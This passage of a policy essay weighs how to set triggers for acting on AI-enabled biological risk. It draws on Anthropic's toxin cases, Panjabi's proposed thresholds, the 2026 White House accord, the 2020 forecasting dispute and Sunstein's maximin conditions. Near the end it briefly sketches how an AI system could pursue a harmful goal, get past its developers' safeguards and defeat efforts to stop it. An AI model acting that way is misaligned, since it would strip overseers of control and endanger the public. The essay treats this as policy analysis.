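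The people involved are working scientists, and Anthropic does "not assert that they intended harm". It withheld the names of their institutions and countries because identifying the scientists could put them at risk. Some had hidden who they were or what they were working on, which is a reason for suspicion. But they were also in places where Anthropic doesn't offer its service, so they would have had a motive to hide even if their research was harmless.

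The research doesn't reveal their intentions either. Work on how a bird influenza virus adapts to mammals might help someone create a dangerous strain, or it might help scientists recognise one that emerges naturally. But according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the findings before publication, called them "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. His conclusion goes further than the published evidence, though he may know more about weapons programmes than the company does.

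The five cases also don't show how common such use is. Anthropic chose them as notable examples and says they "aren't typical misuse". Tabarrok, whose essay on pandemic preparation partly responds to the disclosure, also notes that the base rate is unknown. Anthropic's one broader figure comes from a search of 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, which found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Because Anthropic searched where it expected problems and could count only what it detected, the figure can't be used to estimate misuse among all users or on other companies' models.

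A company's own records can also have gaps. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports a fault that kept flagged messages from being blocked or logged in one group of conversations. Anthropic's later review found no clearly concerning misuse.

Anthropic concludes that filters alone can't separate good uses from bad ones in advanced biology, because the same request may lead to a medicine or a poison. It therefore argues for restricting the strongest abilities to trusted users. The company had already chosen this policy, but the toxin cases support it.

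### The alert that Panjabi did not escalate

*I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* (Panjabi, 2026), an October essay in Fortune, describes an alert from 2023. The White House Situation Room told Panjabi that H5N1, a bird influenza virus, had infected a father and killed his daughter in a remote Cambodian village. If the virus was spreading between people, the government would need to commit billions of dollars within days for vaccines and treatments. The national security adviser asked whether to brief President Biden immediately.

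Panjabi told him to wait. His team had agreed beforehand that sustained spread from person to person would signal an emergency. They compared emergency room data from near the village with data from earlier years and found no unexpected increase. He writes that the agreed trigger kept them from dismissing a real emergency or escalating a false one. The planners of 1976 lacked this protection because they never stated what evidence would change their plan.

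The word "sustained" matters because a trigger that required only some spread between people would have gone off at Fort Dix in 1976. Panjabi had a good reason to wait at the time, since he had looked for a specific sign and not found it, though the lack of a pandemic after the Cambodian cases doesn't prove that he was right.

Panjabi thinks nobody has applied this discipline to AI and biology. Bill Gates had recently warned that AI had crossed several thresholds in 2026, including one for biological attacks. Panjabi agrees that AI had crossed a line, but says "nothing followed" because nobody had decided in advance what should happen. He proposes three signs to watch for and an action to take in response to each.

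| Sign | Action |
|---|---|
| Someone without advanced training in biology uses AI to overcome experimental problems that used to need expert judgement | Have independent evaluators test models before release, instead of relying on what companies disclose |
| Someone orders a worrying AI-generated genetic sequence from a DNA manufacturer, or runs it through an automated laboratory | Build watermarking and tracing into AI tools for biological design |
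| Proof emerges that AI has substantially reduced the hands-on experience needed for dangerous work | Expand screening by DNA manufacturers and remotely operated laboratories, and for machines that make DNA on a laboratory bench |

Panjabi looks for signs that AI is helping people get past physical barriers, namely the need for DNA, equipment and a laboratory. He deliberately does not count an AI model answering a dangerous question as a trigger, because a person would still face those barriers. This fits the trial evidence, in which good written answers did not reliably lead to success in the laboratory.

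He is too harsh in saying that nothing followed. AI companies had tied safeguards to biological thresholds since 2023, and had applied those safeguards before they were sure a model had crossed a threshold. But the companies choose their own thresholds, judge the evidence and can rewrite the rules, and their thresholds don't commit a government to act. Panjabi's proposal would fill that gap.

### Whether anyone would see the signs in time

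In 2023 the government could look for sick people in data that hospitals already collected. Signs of AI misuse are much harder to see. An AI company may be able to see what its users ask, but usually not what they do afterwards in a laboratory. If someone runs a downloaded model on their own computer, there might be no company that can see anything.

Several of Panjabi's actions are also needed to detect the signs. Independent testing could show that AI is helping untrained people, and tracing could show that a sequence came from an AI tool. If a government waits for the signs before introducing these measures, it may never see them. The measures should be permanent, like the emergency-room records in 2023, and the triggers should prompt further steps, such as delaying a model's release or requiring stricter checks on customers.

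A trigger also has to be precise enough for people to agree on whether it has been met. One person could argue that the UK AI Security Institute's internal studies of novices already meet Panjabi's first condition, while another could cite the 2025 trial to argue that nothing has met it yet. Similarly, Gates says AI has crossed the threshold for biological attacks, while Guerra told Owens that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed", though they may mean different thresholds. A usable trigger would have to state which tasks count, how many people must succeed, and how much better they must do than people without AI.

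The third trigger would probably come too late, because Panjabi asks for proof, a rule that Anthropic and OpenAI rejected in 2025. The 2025 trial took about eight months from its start to publication, and downloadable models can catch up with the best closed ones in that time or less. By the time a similar trial proved that a new model was dangerous, people might be able to download one just as good. A company can restrict a model within days if it runs on the company's own computers, but nobody can recall a downloadable model once thousands of people have copied it.

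The second trigger also comes late, when someone is already trying to obtain the material. But a DNA manufacturer that screens orders before filling them could both detect the attempt and stop it. The trigger's value therefore depends almost entirely on how many manufacturers screen orders.

These problems suggest setting more than one threshold of evidence for action. Weak evidence could trigger small, easily reversed steps, such as closer monitoring or a short delay before a model's release, while stronger evidence could justify restrictions that do more harm to research. Neustadt and Fineberg used the same logic to argue for separating the manufacture of the 1976 vaccine from its use.

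### Who has agreed to act

When the alert came in 2023, Panjabi reported to a national security adviser who could go to the president. With AI, responsibility is divided. AI companies control their models, DNA manufacturers decide which orders to fill, and only legislators can require safeguards from companies that don't adopt them voluntarily.

The Trump administration has so far left most of the responsibility with the AI companies. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, not just for machines far beyond human ability.

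*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models for dangers, including biological ones, and a separate internal team should check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor should then assess the controls, and an independent board committee should oversee the whole system and make sure the company fixes any problems. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards.

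The accord is not legally binding, though Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

Outside audits would improve on self-reporting if the auditors are free to publish what they find. But Panjabi objects that the accord largely leaves companies to decide what the safeguards should be and when a risk is serious enough to act on. An auditor can confirm that a company followed its own rules even if those rules are too weak. The accord also can't bind developers who didn't sign it, including the Chinese companies that make many of the best downloadable models.

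Screening DNA orders could help even when someone uses a model from one of those developers, because they would still need the physical material. Screening was one of the two safeguards in the forecasters' influenza scenario, but no country in the 2019 Global Health Security Index required it by law. Panjabi wants the United States to expand screening, but wrote in October 2026 that a bipartisan Senate bill had not advanced since January. Anthropic published five versions of its safety policy over the same period.

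## Forecast or worst case, the dispute of 2020 and its return over AI

Anyone who sets a trigger has to decide whether to plan for the most likely outcome or for the worst one that seems possible. In June 2020 two groups of researchers argued about this as the first wave of COVID-19 receded in Europe. The Stanford epidemiologist John Ioannidis and Nassim Taleb, who had recently published the study of 72 epidemics with Pasquale Cirillo, both said that forecasting had failed. According to the International Institute of Forecasters' *Learning from the positions of Nassim N. Taleb and John P. Ioannidis* (2020), Ioannidis thought policymakers needed forecasts but had received bad ones, while Taleb thought it was a mistake to base such decisions on a single predicted number. In 2026 writers are having much the same argument about AI.

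### The case that forecasting failed

Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner (2020), in *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*, begin with the record.

| Forecast in spring 2020 | What happened |
|---|---|
| New York might need up to 140,000 hospital beds | 18,569 patients were in hospital when intensive care numbers first fell |
| Reopening Georgia could lead to more than 23,000 deaths within a month | 896 people died |
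| About 3,000 Americans a day would be dying by 1 June | 731 died that day |

Ioannidis and colleagues then argue that nobody can fully fix such forecasts, because early data are poor, small errors grow exponentially, and extreme forecasts may get more attention than moderate ones. Acting on a forecast that is too high also does harm. People with heart attacks stayed away from hospitals, and hospitals delayed cancer treatment. They cite an estimate that prolonged lockdown could cause 1.4 million additional deaths from tuberculosis by 2025.

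They conclude that governments should weigh all the effects of a measure and abandon extreme forecasts once better data make them implausible. By June they thought the data favoured concentrating on the places where most people were dying. About half of the deaths in Europe and the United States had been among nursing home residents. They estimated that strict hygiene and intensive testing in nursing homes and hospitals might prevent 70 percent of deaths without large-scale disruption. That seems optimistic, because staff live in the wider community, and the more infections there are there, the harder it is to keep the virus out of a nursing home.

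Critics often accused Ioannidis of wanting to wait for more evidence before doing anything. He and his colleagues call this a distortion. They accept that an immediate lockdown made sense in March, when tens of millions of deaths seemed possible, but object to prolonging it after the estimates had improved.

Their evidence on forecasts is mixed. New York's figure was an upper limit, and the governor announced it within days of the state's stay-at-home order, too early to see how much the order would help. They also count a British swine flu forecast of 3,100 to 65,000 deaths as a failure because 457 people died, but the 65,000 was the government's reasonable worst case, which officials meant for planning. They include a forecast by Ashish Jha, who later worked on the Harvard plan, that American deaths would pass 200,000 in September, because daily deaths fell soon after he made it. Daily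 deaths then rose again, and the total passed 200,000 on 22 September.

Georgia is a better example. Forecasters can't say that the state avoided the predicted deaths by staying closed, because it reopened. People may have remained careful, but a useful forecast would have allowed for that. Later research supports the general complaint. *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models* reports that about two-thirds of the models did no better than assuming that case numbers would stay the same.

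### The case against relying on forecasts

In *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) argue that even an accurate forecast would have been a poor guide. Pandemic deaths have a fat tail, so a forecast of the most likely toll leaves out the events that cause most of the expected harm.

Uncertainty about an epidemic's growth also raises the expected number of cases. Suppose the best guess is that one infection will double ten times, producing 1,024 cases. If eight and twelve doublings are equally likely instead, the average is still ten doublings, but the expected number of cases rises to 2,176, the average of 256 and 4,096. Taleb and colleagues therefore treat poor data as a reason to act sooner.

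They also think governments learn less from waiting than it seems. Many ordinary outbreaks reveal little about extreme ones, and by the time an extreme one is obvious, the cheap measures no longer work. For dangers that can spread through a whole society, they want "evidence of no harm" before anyone takes the risk, and they would act without waiting for evidence of harm.

Finally, Taleb and colleagues argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis fails for risks of losses from which nobody recovers. A person who plays Russian roulette has a five in six chance of surviving one round but only a 16 percent chance of surviving ten, so prize money for each round is no reason to keep playing.

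Taleb and colleagues don't apply this reasoning to every danger. Ioannidis and other colleagues had compared the daily risk of dying of COVID-19 for people under 65 with the risk of dying while driving 13 to 101 miles. Taleb and colleagues reply that car crashes are not contagious. A low risk to each person today therefore says little about how many people an epidemic may kill next month.

They recommend fairly mild measures. They want governments to prevent gatherings where one person could infect many, quarantine travellers from distant places, and encourage cheap precautions such as masks. They regard lockdowns as the consequence of failing to do this early enough. Two of them had called for early precautions in January 2020, so this part of their case does not depend on hindsight.

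Ioannidis and colleagues answered that serious modellers already forecast a range of outcomes. The statistician Andrew Gelman, discussing both papers in *(Some) forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (2020), agreed with Taleb about single numbers but added that forecasting a whole range is "really hard". *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, an evaluation of about 9.7 million forecasts, confirmed this. Ranges that should have contained the true number of cases 95 percent of the time did so less than half the time while cases were growing in three of the waves. Houdroge, Palmer and colleagues (2023) found in *Frequent and unpredictable changes in COVID-19 policies and restrictions reduce the accuracy* that changes in policy were part of the problem.

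The two groups agree that strong action is reasonable when little is known, but disagree about what should happen as knowledge improves. In the journal version of their paper, Ioannidis and colleagues say that methods based on extremes become less useful as data accumulate, while Taleb and colleagues say that the tail stays the same.

For a particular disease, Ioannidis and colleagues are right in principle. If about 1 percent of infected people die, a virus that infects all 7.8 billion people once will kill about 78 million, unless it becomes more lethal. That limit is much lower than anyone could have set before the fatality rate was known, but it is still far above the 450,000 deaths reported by 18 June, so a very large toll remained plausible.

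### Precautions have worst cases too

Taleb and colleagues defend a version of the precautionary principle, the idea that people should avoid steps that might cause harm until someone shows they are safe. In *Paralyzing Principle* (2002), an essay in the magazine Regulation, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes a range of versions. Nobody reasonable would object to the weakest, such as the idea that a government may act before it is certain of a danger. The strongest would require governments to fundamentally change how they regulate.

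A strong version of the precautionary argument is difficult to defend because precautions can also cause disasters. Taleb and colleagues compare early action to wearing a seat belt or buying fire insurance. Ioannidis and colleagues accept the comparison for masks and hand washing, but say that a long lockdown is more like forbidding people to commute, or paying more for fire insurance than the house is worth. They argue that planners who consider extreme numbers of COVID-19 deaths should also consider extreme numbers of deaths from tuberculosis, measles and everything else that a lockdown might make worse.

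Taleb and colleagues unintentionally strengthen this objection. They describe modern economies as so finely tuned that a slight fall in sales could make one industry after another collapse. They blame this on the economy's design, not on the response to the disease. But if they are right about the economy, closing much of it also carries a fat-tailed risk. A government that demanded evidence of no harm before choosing a policy could then neither impose a lockdown nor let the virus spread.

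Maximin runs into the same problem if it means ruling out any option that could end in catastrophe, because every option could. Strictly applied, it still selects an option, but which one depends on how bad a case planners imagine for each. Ioannidis and colleagues ask whether governments should prepare for an event with a chance of 0.1 percent, 0.001 percent or far less, and at what cost. Taleb and colleagues give no probability below which governments need not prepare.

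The average is also more useful than they suggest. Cirillo and Taleb had themselves calculated a finite average of 20.1 million deaths for large epidemics. The estimate is very uncertain, but a planner can still compare it with the cost of a precaution.

Even their closing advice, "if you must panic, it pays to panic early", requires a rough estimate of how likely an outbreak is to become a pandemic. Suppose quarantining travellers costs $1 billion each time a worrying outbreak appears, and saves $100 billion if it prevents a pandemic. The policy saves money overall if more than one in 100 of these outbreaks would otherwise have become a pandemic.

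Ioannidis and colleagues also object that the list of 72 epidemics leaves out millions of small outbreaks. Taleb and colleagues reply that studying extremes requires a list of extremes, and that random samples of 30 epidemics from the list give similar tails. This is a fair defence of their estimate of how fat the tail is, though samples from a list can't reveal what the list leaves out. A government also can't use the list to estimate how often an alarm will prove real. Twenty-five of the 72 epidemics killed more than 200,000 people, but that is no reason to expect a third of new outbreaks to do so.

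### Sunstein's conditions

In *Maximin* (2020), Sunstein called the maximin rule "a terrible idea" for regulation in general, because it is likely to leave people worse off. He allowed some exceptions, such as when the worst case is very bad and not improbable, though ordinary cost-benefit analysis might justify preventing that anyway.

In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024), Sunstein looks more closely at the difficult cases. Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, exists when people can list the possible outcomes but can't assign probabilities to them. Sunstein thinks it is real but fairly rare, because officials can often at least give a range for a probability, such as 1 to 5 percent.

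Sunstein begins with three conditions from the philosopher John Rawls: the probabilities are unknown, the person choosing cares little about gaining more than the cautious option guarantees, and the other options could have unacceptable outcomes. Another philosopher, Stephen Gardiner, adds that the threat must be realistic. When all four conditions hold, maximin is sensible, but Sunstein points out that in real policy disputes people rarely give up so little by being cautious. He therefore asks how much worse one option's worst case is than the other's, and how much people would lose by avoiding it. He thinks maximin makes most sense when that difference is large, the possible gains are similar, and choosing caution does not itself cause very large losses.

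The first two rows of this table use Sunstein's numbers. The third row and the 10 percent chance are additions for illustration.

| Option | Result if things go well | Result if things go badly | Expected value with a 10 percent chance of going badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 10 | −5 | 8.5 |
| Bold, with a slightly worse worst case | 15 | −6 | 12.9 |
| Bold, with a catastrophic worst case | 15 | −600 | −46.5 |

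Maximin ranks the cautious option above both bold ones. By expected value, the first bold option is better than caution unless the chance of things going badly is above 83 percent, while the second, whose worst case is catastrophic, is worse than caution once that chance exceeds 0.83 percent. An official who uses expected value and knows only that the chance is between 2 and 40 percent can therefore choose the first bold option over caution, and caution over the second.

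The possible gains matter as well. If the good outcome were 1,500 instead of 15, the option with the catastrophic worst case would have the higher expected value as long as the chance of disaster was no more than 71 percent. Sunstein warns that regulators who look only at worst cases may prevent "miracles".

He also imagines a society facing many possible catastrophes of unknown probability, along with other serious dangers that are quite likely. If it follows maximin, it may spend everything on the first few catastrophes and have nothing left for a danger with a 90 percent chance of happening.

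A short lockdown in March 2020 came close to meeting Sunstein's conditions for maximin, because the worst case without one was very bad and a few weeks of it would do limited harm. The case for maximin weakened as the lockdown continued and the harm grew. Sunstein writes that removing the worst case for every pandemic risk might mean keeping people at home "today, tomorrow and the day after".

### Lind and the charge of another panic

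In September 2026 the political writer Michael Lind applied the charge of panic to AI in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic* (Lind, 2026). He argues that AI is a set of tools with different uses in medicine, commerce, communications and national security. In his view, existing laws, with some changes, can deal with the dangers of each use, so governments don't need a comprehensive new AI law. He also doubts that the industry can regulate itself, because most of the successes that defenders of self-regulation cite come from industries that can do the public little harm.

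Another sceptical paper, *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* from CSIS, a research institute in Washington, also uses the comparison with COVID-19. It places AI in a series of panics that all proved wrong. One example is a 2019 warning that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions of people, which the paper contrasts with COVID-19's 7 million deaths in three years. But that figure counts only reported deaths, and WHO's estimate of 22.1 million excess deaths makes the warning look about right.

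RealClearWorld's *Stop the AI Panic* (2026) makes the stronger objection that people who warn of catastrophe often don't explain how it would happen. It criticises an essay that compared AI now to the first weeks of COVID-19 but described no harm beyond lost jobs. The objection is weaker for biological misuse, because the danger is an epidemic that someone starts deliberately, and epidemics are familiar.

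The best reply to Lind is that existing law mostly acts after the damage is done. The threat of prosecutions and lawsuits discourages a company from releasing a dangerous product, but the company can't lose more than it owns. If it is worth $100 billion and its product does $10 trillion of damage, it can pay for only 1 percent of the harm. Lind's point that AI is many tools doesn't remove the problem, because a single model can help both a doctor and someone planning an attack, and a medical regulator may see only the first use.

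Not all the warnings are failed predictions, either. Lawfare reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written that "Nothing here is intended to communicate certainty or even likelihood". This caveat is honest, but it leaves a planner where officials were in 1976, when they knew only that there was a "strong possibility" of swine flu.

Lind's worry about rushed regulation is reasonable, and some people who take the danger seriously share it. LawAI, a research institute, recommends policies that improve safety while doing little harm to innovation and that preserve governments' ability to act later. These policies are easier to justify than a ban because they are useful even if an extreme forecast turns out to be wrong.

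### Carpenter and the insurers

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, thinks governments can learn a lot about an AI disaster before one happens. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) notes that insurers usually estimate losses from past events, which they can't do for AI. Insurers had the same problem with terrorism after the attacks of September 2001, so in 2002 Congress created a programme under which the government shares the losses from very large attacks.

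Since 2016 the Treasury has also run a yearly data call, in which officials write a detailed scenario of an attack and insurers estimate what they would have to pay. All but the smallest insurers have had to take part since 2017, and at least 90 percent respond. The 2026 scenario combines the destruction of data centres in Virginia with a cyberattack on a large cloud company. Estimated losses in an earlier scenario, about nuclear power plants, exceeded $240 billion. The whole terrorism programme costs the government between $4 million and $7 million a year.

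Carpenter and colleagues want a similar exercise for AI. Insurers already know how to estimate the cost of a ruined building or a week without computers, and much of that knowledge applies whether or not AI caused the damage. Writing the scenarios would also help officials think of countermeasures. Carpenter and colleagues expect the exercise to calm exaggerated fears, because insurers would have to put numbers on them.

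The strongest reply is that the numbers would measure only the damage from an attack, not its likelihood. If an insurer estimates that an attack would cost $240 billion, the expected loss is $2.4 billion a year at a 1 percent annual chance, but $240,000 a year at a chance of one in a million. Lind could accept every estimate of damage and still think the scenario was fantasy.

CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* proposes a national database of AI incidents to supply the missing data on how often losses occur and how large they are. It also warns that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and that insurers learned to price the risk without learning to make their customers safer. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose money if a specified disaster happens. The extra interest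 buyers demand would show roughly how likely they think the disaster is, but they would have no better record to work from than anyone else.

Neither method works for extinction, since nobody would be left to pay or collect. Trout (2024), who proposes compulsory disaster insurance for AI developers, accepts that governments couldn't cover such a loss either. Carpenter and colleagues admit that AI disasters might be global and might trigger one another, which would make them much harder to estimate than a single attack. Their proposal is most useful for very large disasters that insurers and governments would survive. It would cost a few million dollars a year, so it would be worth trying even if it helped only with those.

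### Where the comparison breaks down

Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, distinguishes AI safety from AI doom, and the comparison with pandemics is much weaker for doom. Researchers can study hundreds of past epidemics. They disagree about how often severe pandemics occur, but they are arguing about the same kind of event and can check one another's figures. No AI system has caused an extinction or anything close to one. Sunstein asks on what basis anyone could choose among 10, 20, 40 and 60 percent for the chance that AI will cause horrific harm within 50 years.

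Taleb and colleagues answer the objection that a particular disaster has never happened with the example of an approaching asteroid. Nobody needs to wait and see what it does, they write, because other asteroids have struck the Earth and scientists can calculate the physics. Extinction caused by AI has no precedents, and researchers have no agreed equivalent of the physics. Without past events to measure, nobody can estimate how fat the tail is.

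Warnings about extinction rest mainly on arguments about how very capable systems would behave, and on trends in what AI can do. The trends are well documented, and AI has repeatedly advanced faster than experts expected. But extinction would take further steps, so people who agree about the trends can still reach very different conclusions about the risk. Suppose a very capable system would have to pursue a harmful goal, get past its developers' safeguards and then defeat everyone's attempts to stop it. If each step has a 90 percent chance, given the ones before, the chance of all three is 73 percent. At 50 percent each it is 12.5 percent, and at 10 percent each it is 0.1 percent.

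People could never have a record of their own extinction, so the lack of one does not show that the danger is small. But it does make a mistaken estimate harder to correct. In 2020 new figures on infections and deaths arrived every day, and within months researchers had a much better idea of how lethal the virus was. Failed safeguards and cases of misuse provide some evidence about AI, but nobody knows how to convert that evidence into a probability of extinction.

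The downsides of caution also differ. The only harm in stopping a virus comes from the measures used, because nobody loses anything valuable when it disappears. Stopping AI would also mean giving up new medicines and other benefits, which might be very large. That makes a complete ban on AI harder to defend under Sunstein's conditions than an early quarantine for travellers.

A pandemic that someone starts with the help of AI falls between the two cases. Past epidemics give some idea of how much damage it could do, though an engineered pathogen might be worse than any of them. They are little help in estimating how often people will attempt an attack or succeed. Planners can still judge whether a precaution is worth its cost under a range of possible probabilities, and several of the measures Tabarrok recommends would be useful against natural outbreaks even if no attack ever came.
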